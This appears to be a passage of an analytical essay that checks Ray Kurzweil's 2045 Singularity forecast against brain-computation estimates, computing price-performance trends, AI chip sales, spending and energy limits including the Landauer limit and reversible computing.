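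Kurzweil estimates memory separately from calculations per second. An expert masters about 100,000 "chunks" of knowledge in one field, such as the board positions that a chess master recognises. If this is 1 per cent of what a person knows, the total is 10^7 chunks. Kurzweil allows 10^6 bits per chunk, based on his experience of building systems that store such knowledge, which gives a person a functional memory of 10^13 bits. Storing the state of every connection in the brain would take 10^18 bits, at 10^4 bits for each of 10^14 connections. This detailed estimate is 100,000 times the functional one, compared with a thousandfold gap for calculation.

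Memory can be a tighter limit than processing speed in practice. Carlsmith reports that Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation but could not store the strengths of all its synapses, which would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. A world with 10^35 cps of new machines would reach Kurzweil's billionfold ratio even if it had too little memory to keep them busy.

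### The total for humanity

Kurzweil treats the human total as constant, and in his talk he says it will still be the same order of magnitude in fifty years. The exact population hardly matters as long as he is rounding to powers of ten. Using today's population of about eight billion lowers the total from 10^26 to 8 × 10^25 cps, which moves the date when machines exceed it a billionfold in his formula forward by less than three months.

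The figure for one brain affects the total far more than the population does, so the table keeps the population at eight billion and varies only the brain figure. The fourth column compares the human total with the 10^35 cps of new machines that Kurzweil expects in a single year in the mid-2040s. The last column gives the year in which his appendix formula, assuming a trillion dollars of annual spending, reaches a billion times the human total.

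| cps per brain | What the figure counts | Total for 8 billion people | 10^35 cps as a multiple of the total | Year the formula reaches a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Scaled-up retina or sound-localisation model | 8 × 10^23 | 125 billion | 2043 |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil's working figure | 8 × 10^25 | 1.25 billion | 2048 |
| 10^18 | Spiking neural network | 8 × 10^27 | 12.5 million | 2052 |
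| 10^19 | Kurzweil's figure for every connection in detail | 8 × 10^28 | 1.25 million | 2054 |
| 10^22 | Electrical behaviour of each cell | 8 × 10^31 | 1,250 | 2060 |
| 10^25 | Chemistry of each cell | 8 × 10^34 | 1.25 | 2066 |

Eleven orders of magnitude in the brain estimate move the date by only 23 years. The multiple, however, falls in direct proportion to the estimate, and in the bottom row the machines of the mid-2040s barely match humanity. Anyone who takes the figure of a billion seriously, and not just the rough date, needs to know the brain's capacity much better than anyone now does. (Whether adding up separate brains gives a meaningful quantity at all is a further question.)

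### How much does an error delay the date?

Kurzweil says his forecast of the Singularity "does not depend on the precision of these calculations". If he had underestimated the brain by a factor of a thousand, which he thinks unlikely, the Singularity would come only about eight years later. He puts the delay at about fifteen years for a factor of a million and about twenty-one for a billion.

Kurzweil explains in his endnotes that a factor of a thousand is ten doublings, or ten years at one doubling a year. He cuts the ten years to eight because he expects the doubling time to keep shrinking, so that each further thousandfold increase takes a little less time than the one before.

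His appendix formula lets us check the numbers. For $1,000 to buy 10^26 cps, the growing term in the formula has to reach 37, since the formula then subtracts 11. If the brain needs more computing by d orders of magnitude, the term has to reach 37 + d instead, and the extra time is

delay = 81.7 × ln(1 + d/37) years.

For a thousandfold, a millionfold and a billionfold error (d = 3, 6 and 9) that takes effect in the late 2040s, Kurzweil's formula gives delays of 6.4, 12.3 and 17.8 years, somewhat shorter than the delays he states. His delays match the formula almost exactly if the extra growth begins around 2032, when it gives 7.7, 14.8 and 21.3 years. Given his assumptions, the claim is sound and slightly conservative.

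The delays Kurzweil gave in 2005 depend on the assumption that the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the doubling time is a constant T, an error by a factor of k delays the date by T × log2(k), so each additional factor of a thousand adds the same delay. In his 2024 book, he says price-performance doubles about every sixteen months. The table compares the delays at that pace, and at two others, with those he gave in 2005.

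| Assumption about growth | Error of a thousand | Error of a million | Error of a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's figures (2005) | 8 years | 15 years | 21 years |
| His formula, from late 2048 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Constant doubling every 12 months | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Constant doubling every 16 months | 13 | 27 | 40 |
| Constant doubling every 24 months | 20 | 40 | 60 |

If computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months, underestimating the brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand would move 2045 to about 2058, a factor of a million to about 2072, and a factor of a billion to about 2085. These delays reflect only the error in the brain estimate. A constant doubling time would also make the starting date later than 2045, because Kurzweil needs the doubling time to shrink to reach 10^26 cps per $1,000 by the 2040s.

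The thousandfold error in the first column is the most worrying, because it is the difference between Kurzweil's figures of 10^16 and 10^19 cps. If functional simulation misses something essential and a machine has to simulate every connection, the delay is eight years on his account, or thirteen if the doubling time stays at sixteen months. For the error to be a factor of a million or more, the brain would have to need at least 10^22 cps, and Carlsmith puts the chance of that below one in ten. If instead 10^14 cps is enough, the formula reaches a billion about four and a half years sooner.

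Sandberg and Bostrom's projections depend heavily on the growth one assumes. For each level of detail, they estimated the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy a sufficient computer, once from the trend for commodity computers and once from the trend for supercomputers. Going from the electrical to the chemical level multiplies the required computing power by exactly a thousand, which moves the date from 2033 to 2044 on the supercomputer trend and from 2068 to 2087 on the commodity trend. These delays of eleven and nineteen years correspond to doubling times of about 13 and 23 months. Neither trend gets faster over time, and both delays are longer than Kurzweil's eight years.

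## Has computing become cheaper as fast as the forecast required?

Computing has become much cheaper since 2005, but more slowly than Kurzweil's formula predicted. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when the 2005 book came out. His formula predicted about 220,000 times as much by 2023. He nevertheless writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". If prices keep falling at the pace he reports, $1,000 will not buy the 10^26 calculations per second he assigns to all human brains until about 2076, three decades later than he forecast.

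### The law of accelerating returns

The forecast rests on Kurzweil's theory of technological progress, the law of accelerating returns. In 2001 he presented it as a rule for every evolutionary process, biological or technological. Each stage uses the best methods of the one before, so progress speeds up. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in improving it, which makes the growth rate itself grow. A particular method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, works until it exhausts its potential, and then another replaces it.

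The equations for computing in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* reduce to dW/dt = kNW, where W is knowledge of how to build computers, N is the resources devoted to computing and k is a constant. Computing power per dollar is proportional to W, so its doubling time stays constant if N does and halves if N doubles. Kurzweil calls this proportionality conservative because the gains from independent inventions, such as a better circuit and a better algorithm, multiply rather than add.

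The forecast depends heavily on how strongly knowledge feeds back on its own growth. Suppose dW/dt = W^a, where W is the stock of knowledge. If a is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If a is greater than 1, W becomes infinite at a definite date, which Kurzweil rejects because matter and energy appear to be finite. He prefers dW/dt = W + W ln W, where the second term represents a network effect, and this also leads to double exponential growth. He doesn't consider an a below 1, which would mean that each improvement is harder to find than the last. With a = 1/2, knowledge grows only as the square of time. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay written for the twentieth anniversary of the 2005 book, makes the same objection, that progress accelerates indefinitely only if capabilities keep accumulating faster than difficulties do. The equations don't guarantee this, so we have to look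 at the prices.

### Kurzweil's own record

In 2001 Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. The line curved upwards because the doubling time had shrunk from three years to one. His 2024 book charts the best price-performance achieved since 1939, in cps per 2023 dollar, and describes the trend as "a roughly straight line". A straight line means a fixed doubling time, but the 2045 date requires one that keeps shrinking.

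The chart begins with Konrad Zuse's Z2, a German computer that did 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar. It ends with a Google computer that did 130 billion, Kurzweil says in *AI escape velocity*, an interview with Bessemer Venture Partners. That is about a 20-quadrillionfold increase in 84 years, or 54 doublings of about nineteen months each.

The formula closely fits the period Kurzweil already had data for but overshoots in the period he was predicting. From 1939 to 2005 it implies 39.9 doublings, and his figures imply 40.6. From 2005 to 2023 it implies 17.8, but his figures imply only 13.5. The doubling time did get shorter, from nineteen and a half months before 2005 to sixteen after it, but the formula required it to fall below eleven by 2023.

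At 130 billion cps per dollar, $1,000 buys 1.3 × 10^14 cps. The formula gives 1.1 × 10^16 for 2023, about eighty times more. Slower growth since 2005 accounts for a factor of twenty, and the best 2005 machine on the new chart was already a factor of four below the formula. *Halfway to the Singularity*, which uses the list of machines in the new book's appendix, also finds a shortfall of two orders of magnitude.

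### What counts as a calculation on a modern chip?

According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, the Google computer is the TPU v5e, a chip for AI work. Its place on the chart depends on the assumed price, because Google rented these chips out rather than selling them. It also depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. Scientific programs often need 64 bits and older graphics programs used 32, but neural networks can work with 16, 8 or sometimes 4. A chip can do more arithmetic per second on shorter numbers because they take up less circuitry and memory.

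Google Cloud's *TPU v5e* gives the chip's peak speed as 393 trillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers and 197 trillion on 16-bit numbers. To reach 130 billion operations per second per dollar, the chip would have to cost about $3,000 at the 8-bit speed or $1,500 at the 16-bit speed. Google Cloud's *Enabling next-generation AI workloads* listed it at $1.20 an hour in November 2023, so $3,000 would rent one for about three and a half months. The higher price seems more plausible for a datacentre chip, which suggests that Kurzweil counted 8-bit operations.

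He has since extended the chart. In a talk that The Singju Post transcribed, he credits a new Nvidia chip with half a trillion calculations per second. In March 2025, according to a transcript in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), he put the total gain since 1939 at 75 quadrillionfold, which agrees with half a trillion per dollar. (On the radio programme Science Friday he paired the same multiple with 135 billion, but 135 billion would make it about 19 quadrillion.)

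Half a trillion is four times the Google figure, and part of the rise probably comes from a change in number format. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has price and speed data for Nvidia's GB300, a leading 2025 chip. The data give about 0.18 trillion 8-bit operations per second per dollar, or 0.36 trillion with 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's chips can also skip zeros when at least half of the numbers are zero, which raises their nominal speed. Unless Kurzweil assumed a much lower price, he seems to have counted 4-bit operations, the speedup from skipping zeros, or both.

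In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) criticise this kind of mixing in Huang's law, a claim about the rapid progress of Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. They say that the claim nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress by combining formats from 16 bits down to 4. Shorter numbers are also less useful. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, reports that AI models on Nvidia chips lose quality when they run in 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers. Gains from shortening numbers will also run out, because a number needs at least one bit, and 8 bits can be halved only three times before reaching that limit.

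If the 2005 machine used 32-bit numbers, counting bits instead of operations would reduce the gain from 11,200-fold to 2,800-fold and lengthen the doubling time from sixteen months to nineteen.

But 8-bit arithmetic seems fair for testing the 2005 forecast. Kurzweil said in his 2001 note that his figures after 2000 assumed cheap calculations that simulate connections between neurons, and AI chips specialise in very similar calculations. If anything, the comparison favours him, because chip specifications count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, while simulating one connection takes both. One could reasonably halve every chip figure in this section.

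### What $1,000 buys now

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power the average dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format, adds up the results for all chips sold, and divides by the total buyers paid. In the last quarter of 2025, a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, which is equivalent to 1.8 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second for $1,000. Kurzweil's formula gives 1.1 × 10^17 cps for $1,000 at that time. If a brain does 10^16 cps, the formula predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of eleven brains, but it bought about a fiftieth of one brain's.

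The table shows the same conversion for two individual chips. The H100 was Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, and the TPU v6e has the best value for money of any chip in Epoch's data.

| End of 2025 | 16-bit operations per second per $1,000 | 8-bit operations per second per $1,000 | Formula's figure divided by the 8-bit figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 3.8 × 10^13 | 7.6 × 10^13 | 1,400 |
| Average AI chip sold | 8.8 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^14 | 630 |
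| Google TPU v6e | 2.3 × 10^14 | 4.5 × 10^14 | 240 |

The TPU row is biased in favor of Google's chip, because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the Nvidia prices include Nvidia's large profit margin. If competition cut that margin, $1,000 might buy two or three times as much computing, but that gain could happen only once. The prices also exclude the server around the chip, and the speeds are peaks that real programs seldom reach. Adjusting for inflation would narrow the gap, because Kurzweil's formula uses older dollars, which were worth more, but inflation since 2005 accounts for less than a factor of two. None of these corrections is nearly large enough to close a gap of several hundredfold.

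Epoch's sales figures for 2026 are incomplete. If its trend has continued, $1,000 buys about 2.4 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second in October 2026, while the formula gives 2 × 10^17 for that date.

### When would $1,000 buy 10^26 cps?

Price-performance has to double 39.5 times to get from the 2023 figure on Kurzweil's chart, 1.3 × 10^14 cps, to 10^26. At sixteen months per doubling, that takes 52.6 years, until 2076. Starting from the Nvidia chip in his 2025 talk gives 2075, so the choice between his last two data points hardly matters.

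Sixteen months is at the fast end of the estimates. In that 2025 talk Kurzweil mentions a 50 per cent annual fall in the price of information technology, which would mean a doubling every year, but his chart implies a fall of about 40 per cent. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar grew by 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, which doubles it every 1.7 years (90 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance, so it is about 37 times more cost-effective. That is one doubling every 21 months for nine years, almost the same rate as Epoch AI's estimate. Kurzweil's formula implies a gain of about 770 times over those years.

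Other estimates show slower improvement. In the announcement of its hardware database, Epoch AI estimated that leading AI chips became 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. Del Sozzo and colleagues, who studied Nvidia's datacentre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025, found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years while release prices doubled about every five years. Combining the two trends, 16-bit speed per dollar doubled about every two years. The doubling time for 32-bit speed per dollar was two and a half years.

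Each row of the table starts from the end of 2025, when $1,000 bought an average of 1.8 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second. The third column gives the year when $1,000 buys the computing power of one brain, taken as 10^16 calculations per second (cps). Kurzweil's formula puts that year at 2023.

| Pace of improvement per dollar | Doubling time | One brain for $1,000 | All human brains for $1,000 |
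|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2024 book | 16 months | 2034 | 2078 |
| Epoch AI, average chip sold | 1.7 years | 2036 | 2092 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit speed and release price combined | 2 years | 2038 | 2104 |
| Epoch AI, leading chips | 2.6 years | 2041 | 2129 |

A date in the 2120s is not a reliable prediction, since there is little reason to expect any trend in computing hardware to last a century. Estimates of the pace differ by a factor of two, which moves the one-brain milestone by seven years and the all-brains milestone by fifty. Still, the forecast for 2045 is wrong under every one of them. To get from 1.8 × 10^14 to 10^26 by mid-2045, price-performance would have to double every six months for almost twenty years, while the fastest doubling time that Kurzweil reported for the twentieth century was one year.

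At the sixteen-month pace, $1,000 buys about 1.2 × 10^19 cps in 2045. If the world spends a trillion dollars on computing that year, as Kurzweil assumes, the new machines have about 120 times the capacity of all human brains instead of a billion times. Each tenfold increase in spending would bring the billionfold date forward by about four and a half years. *Halfway to the Singularity* treats 10^19 cps per $1,000 as the most one could hope for in 2045 and 10^15 to 10^16 as much more likely. This range seems too pessimistic, because even growth at Epoch's 30 per cent a year would give more than 2 × 10^16.

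Chips also need data to work on, and memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the size and bandwidth of the memory attached to Nvidia's chips doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. After allowing for rising prices, memory bandwidth per dollar doubles about once a decade. Programs that constantly fetch data therefore gain far less than the peak speeds suggest, and a simulated brain with 10^14 connections might well be such a program.

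### Did more spending speed things up?

In Kurzweil's model, growing investment shortens the doubling time, and investment has grown. Epoch AI's figures for AI chips total about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars. If investment, N in his equations, rose sixteenfold, price-performance should have been doubling sixteen times as fast at the end of the period as at the start.

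In Epoch's data, performance per dollar grew only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year. Epoch attributes the acceleration to buyers moving to Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, and says that growth comes in such spurts. Over the three years as a whole, the pace was no faster than it had been since 2016, when far less money was going into these chips.

This test is imperfect. AI chips are only part of the world's computing, so total spending rose less than sixteenfold, and money spent on research in 2025 may make chips cheaper in 2028. Kurzweil's model treats spending as paying for knowledge. It leaves out the seller's profit, which spending also pays for when customers compete for scarce chips. In the short run, a rush of investment can keep prices up.

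### S-curves and new paradigms

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, has long objected that exponential growth in nature is usually the early part of an S-curve, which flattens as it approaches a ceiling. The simplest version is the logistic equation, dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K), where P is the growing quantity, r its initial growth rate and K the ceiling. P grows at 99 per cent of its initial rate when it is 1 per cent of K, at 90 per cent when it is 10 per cent of K, and at half when it is half of K. A long straight line on Kurzweil's chart is therefore compatible with a ceiling a hundred times above the last point.

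*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, estimates a ceiling on computing per dollar. It multiplies the most calculations a joule of energy could support by the number of joules a dollar can buy, and spreads the result over a machine life of ten years. This gives a maximum of 10^23 floating-point operations a year per dollar, against a starting value of 10^18. In Kurzweil's units the maximum is about 3 × 10^18 per second for $1,000, some 30 million times less than the 10^26 in his forecast.

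Today's chips are at less than 0.01 per cent of that ceiling, so a logistic curve would show no slowing yet, and the shortfall since 2005 must have other causes. At Kurzweil's sixteen-month pace, chips would reach the ceiling in about 2045, when he expects the Singularity.

The *GATE* estimate is uncertain, and according to the model's documentation, other bottlenecks might take effect first. It is also a limit on the total cost of computing, including electricity, while Kurzweil's $1,000 covers only the machine. A machine with 10^26 cps could in principle sell for $1,000, but at *GATE*'s best efficiency and very low energy price it would use about $200,000 of electricity an hour. A different technology might be more efficient, since the Landauer limit allows far more calculation per joule than *GATE* does.

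Kurzweil accepts that each method of building computers follows an S-curve, but says that a new method takes over when progress with the old one slows. He counted five such methods up to 2001: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits. He expected transistors on a chip to shrink to a few atoms across by 2019 at the latest, and another method to continue the trend from there. In 2024 he still expected growth to continue after transistors reach their physical limits.

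The history of computing is evidence for Kurzweil's forecast. Anyone who predicted in 1945 or 1965 that computing would stop getting cheaper once the devices then in use reached their limits would have been badly wrong. A trend fitted to graphics chips since 2016 covers only the current paradigm. Del Sozzo and colleagues also conclude that Nvidia's chips improved faster than Moore's law, so the move from general-purpose to specialised processors has kept prices falling for longer than shrinking transistors alone would have.

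That move is not a sixth paradigm in Kurzweil's sense, though, because the last two machines on his chart are still integrated circuits. Since 2017 Nvidia has added tensor cores, units that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one step, and the first version did 64 multiply-and-add operations per clock cycle. It also shortened its number formats. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates, from limited data, that the two changes together make chips roughly ten times as fast as they are with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Without such changes, according to Epoch AI, operations per second grew by only about 20 per cent a year, doubling every 3.8 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe specialisation as a way to keep improving "at least temporarily". If it counts as a new paradigm, it is hard to say what wouldn't, and the law can no longer be wrong about paradigms, although it can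 still be wrong about speed.

The economist William Nordhaus assembled a longer record of the cost of computing, which AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* summarises, but it does not settle the argument either. He measured the cost of a standardised set of operations, adjusted for consumer prices, and gave a separate growth rate for each epoch. This is more cautious than fitting one curve to a century of data, because it does not predict the growth rate in the next epoch. AI Impacts also noticed that the vertical axis of one of his charts seems to be wrong by about seven orders of magnitude. Such an error would not affect the growth rates, but it would shift the date when computing reaches a fixed level, such as 10^26 cps, by 31 years at Kurzweil's current pace.

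The case for 2045 now depends on a technology that nobody sells yet. It would have to arrive soon, close a gap of several hundredfold, and then improve faster than any of the five paradigms before it. Kurzweil's history gives some reason to expect a successor to today's chips, but much less reason to expect one that doubles price-performance every six months until 2045.

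## How much machinery and power would the 2045 figure take?

At the end of 2026, the world's AI chips will have a combined peak speed of about 10^23 calculations per second (cps), counting operations on 8-bit numbers. That is a thousandth of the 10^26 cps that Kurzweil estimates for all human brains combined, and a trillionth of the 10^35 cps that he expected the world to add in a single year in the mid-2040s. With chips as efficient as today's, running 10^35 cps would take more than a billion times the energy that the world now uses. Even at the physical limit of efficiency for ordinary logic, it would take about fourteen times the world's current energy use.

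### Installed capacity

Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, estimated that in 2007, two years after Kurzweil's book came out, the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second, and that this capacity was growing by 58 per cent a year. In a passage that Mother Jones (2011) reproduced, they called the 2007 figure roughly comparable to the maximum number of nerve impulses one human brain can fire in a second, about 10^17. At Kurzweil's 10^16 cps per brain, it equalled only 640 human brains.

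Memory was much further along. Hilbert and López put the world's storage in 2007 at 2.9 × 10^20 bytes. Kurzweil allows 10^13 bits for one person's functional memory, so that was enough for about 230 million people. But storage was growing by only 23 per cent a year, and at that rate it would not reach a billion times humanity's functional memory until about 2125.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold in recent years. It gives the total in H100-equivalents, which are calculated by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) lists Huawei's 910B chip at 560 to 800 trillion 8-bit operations per second and counts it as about a third of an H100, so one H100 does about 2 × 10^15 operations per second.

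Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, or 4 × 10^22 cps, by the end of 2025, according to Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Around 16 million were probably running, if buyers take about three months to install a chip. Sales are growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which implies roughly 33 million more in 2026. That would bring the total sold to about 53 million, or 10^23 cps, which equals ten million brains at Kurzweil's rate.

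Most of Epoch's estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, which hardly matters when the targets are three and twelve orders of magnitude away. The database leaves out phones, personal computers and ordinary servers. If the combined capacity of general-purpose computers has kept growing at 58 per cent a year since 2007, they now do about 4 × 10^22 instructions per second, so including them would raise the total by less than half.

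### If growth continued

The table starts from 10^23 cps at the end of 2026 and gives the year when the world's machines together would reach each level. The first two growth rates are Epoch's. The third is the average growth rate between Hilbert and López's 2007 figure and the figure for today's AI chips, though the two don't measure quite the same thing.

| Growth in capacity | Basis | 10^26 cps | 10^35 cps |
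|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year | Chip sales since 2022 | 2032 | 2050 |
| 2.5-fold a year | Chip sales since 2024 | 2034 | 2057 |
| 1.65-fold a year | Average since 2007 | 2040 | 2082 |

Kurzweil expected yearly output of computing capacity to match humanity's capacity in the early 2030s. At the current pace, chips would reach that level slightly late and the 2045 figure of 10^35 about twelve years late. To reach 10^35 by mid-2045, capacity would have to grow almost 4.5-fold every year for eighteen and a half years.

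Growth has been that fast only briefly. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100 chip, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch also sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

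### A trillion dollars a year

The computing capacity sold each year equals spending multiplied by computing per dollar. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much each year, spending must be growing by nearly 70 per cent a year. At 2026 prices, that year's chips cost something like $300 billion. At that growth rate, spending would pass Kurzweil's trillion dollars in 2029 and reach about $19 trillion in 2034, a sixth of today's world economy.

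Kurzweil's $1 trillion figure has held up well. It was for all spending on computation, by 2030, and would be about $1.7 trillion in today's money. The chip figure leaves out servers, networks and buildings. Alphabet alone plans capital spending of $195 to $205 billion in 2026, according to GSFM's *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026), though not all of it will buy computers. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4 per cent of GDP in early 2026, or over $400 billion a year, double its earlier share of GDP.

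Spending probably can't keep growing at this rate until 2034, though. Capital spending by the biggest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were on course to spend more on capital, combined, than their operations brought in by the third quarter. They can borrow, and a later Epoch study of the AI company Anthropic concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers. But borrowers have to repay the loans out of what the machines earn. You thinks continued scaling would eventually require an economic transformation.

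If spending levelled off at a trillion dollars a year and prices kept falling at the present rate, a year's output would reach 10^26 cps in about 2042. Kurzweil might reply that he predicts an economic transformation, in which income from machines as capable as people would pay for more machines. This is coherent, but his calculation of 2045 leaves out that feedback.

### What the machines would draw

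The Landauer limit, which Carlsmith used to cap the brain's computing, also applies to machines. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived it in 1961. Erasing a memory cell that could hold 0 or 1 sets it to a known value, which reduces the disorder in the cell. Disorder in the surroundings must rise by at least as much, so the erasure releases heat. The least heat per bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Cooling the chip lowers the limit, but the refrigerator then uses at least as much energy as the chip saves.

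If each calculation erases one bit, 10^35 calculations per second take at least 290 terawatts, while the world uses about 20 terawatts of energy in all forms. Each of Kurzweil's $1,000 machines does 10^26 calculations per second and would draw 290 kilowatts. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, it would use $1,000 of electricity in about a day and a half. The 290 terawatts would power only one year's production, and the machines from earlier years would need power too.

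The assumption that each calculation erases only one bit is also generous. A conventional circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers contains a few hundred logic gates, and most of them discard information. If each calculation erases 350 bits, the minimum energy per calculation rises to about 10^-18 joules, and 10^35 cps would need 100,000 terawatts, more than half of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

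Real chips use far more energy than this. The B300, which made up most of the AI computing capacity that Nvidia was selling at the start of 2026, has a rated power of 1,400 watts in Epoch AI's data and about 2.5 times the speed of an H100. It therefore uses 2.8 × 10^-13 joules per 8-bit operation, about 100 million times the Landauer limit for one bit. Google's TPU v7 uses somewhat less, at 2.1 × 10^-13 joules. These figures use the manufacturers' ratings at peak speed, and a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips because of its servers and other equipment.

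The table also includes the brain, which does 10^16 cps on 20 watts if Kurzweil's estimate is right. The last column shows how much computing capacity 20 terawatts could power, as a multiple of the all-human total.

| Basis | Joules per calculation | Power for 10^26 cps | Power for 10^35 cps | Human totals that 20 TW could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300, chip only | 2.8 × 10^-13 | 28 TW | 28 billion TW | 0.7 |
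| Human brain | 2 × 10^-15 | 0.2 TW | 200 million TW | 100 |
| Landauer limit, 350 bits erased | 10^-18 | 100 MW | 100,000 TW | 200,000 |
| Landauer limit, one bit erased | 2.9 × 10^-21 | 290 kW | 290 TW | 70 million |

If built with today's chips, a single $1,000 machine of the kind Kurzweil forecast for the mid-2040s would draw 28 terawatts, more power than the world uses, just to match humanity (first row). Even with the world's entire present energy supply, ordinary computing could never exceed about 70 million times the human total (last row), a fourteenth of the billionfold figure.

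Energy efficiency will improve, but nobody knows how fast. By Epoch's estimates, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024 and its power capacity every ten months. This implies that computing per watt grows by about 43 per cent a year. The chips' ratings suggest slower progress. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, uses 6.3 × 10^-13 joules per operation by the same calculation, so the B300 improved on it by about 18 per cent a year.

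At the faster rate, running 10^26 cps in 2034 would take about 3 terawatts including data-centre overheads, nearly as much electricity as the world generates today. At the slower rate, it would take 15 terawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the power of all the AI chips sold by early 2026 at just over 10 gigawatts before overheads, so either figure would require a huge expansion of the power supply. This is a second reason to doubt that growth of 2.5-fold a year can last until 2034.

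If efficiency improved by 43 per cent every year until 2045, 10^35 cps would still need about a million times the world's present energy use. Ordinary chips would therefore run out of power before they reached the Landauer limit. Even on the faster trend, their energy use per operation would still be well above that limit in 2045.

### Reversible computing

In chapter 3, Kurzweil first recommends saving energy by running many slow processors in parallel, as the brain does with its hundred trillion connections. A chip's power rises with the square of its voltage, and slower chips can run at lower voltages, so spreading the work over more of them uses less energy. He accepts that this won't be enough, because each processor still erases bits. For the rest he relies on reversible computing, which calculates without throwing information away.

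An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and the output doesn't show which. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can always be recovered from its output. Landauer showed that operations like NOT have no minimum energy requirement. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli later described gates that compute AND reversibly. Toffoli's gate takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, which pass through unchanged, and running the gate again restores the starting state.

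These gates keep their inputs, so a long calculation fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would use up all the energy that the gates had saved. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed how to avoid this. The computer runs the program forwards, copies out the answer, and then runs the program backwards, which returns every intermediate bit to its starting value without erasing anything. Only erasing the copied answer has to use energy. The method takes about twice as many steps and needs enough memory to hold the intermediate results. Kurzweil adds that Fredkin designed gates that do the reversing as they go, and that programmers could keep their usual methods.

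He adds that reading out the answer produces heat, though usually very little compared with the calculation. Random errors matter more, because correcting an error erases information. If one operation in 10^10 goes wrong, he says, reversible logic cuts the energy by a factor of 10^10 and no further. That would still be ample, reducing 290 terawatts to 29 kilowatts.

Kurzweil needs much less than that. To run on one kilowatt, about as much as a small electric heater uses, his $1,000 machine could spend only 10^-23 joules per calculation, 28 billion times less than the B300 uses. It could then erase at most one bit in every 290 calculations. At 350 gates per calculation, only about one gate in 100,000 could discard a bit. All other losses, such as electrical resistance and leakage, would have to fit within the same kilowatt.

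Resistance is the harder problem. An ordinary chip switches a wire by charging it and then dumping the charge, which turns the energy into heat. A reversible circuit has to raise and lower the voltage gradually and return the charge to the power supply. The loss per switch is then roughly proportional to the speed, so a circuit running at a tenth of the speed loses about a tenth as much energy per operation, but it takes ten times as many chips to do the same work per second. Leakage limits the savings, because transistors leak current all the time and a slower operation leaks for longer.

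Reversible computing therefore saves energy by using more hardware, and Kurzweil's forecast is about how much hardware $1,000 will buy. For the forecast to hold, $1,000 must buy chips that deliver 10^26 cps while running slowly enough to stay cool. In his favour, buyers would have a strong reason to buy more chips and run them slowly if the electricity for a machine cost as much as the machine itself every day and a half. They have much less reason today, when an AI chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts costs about $43,000.

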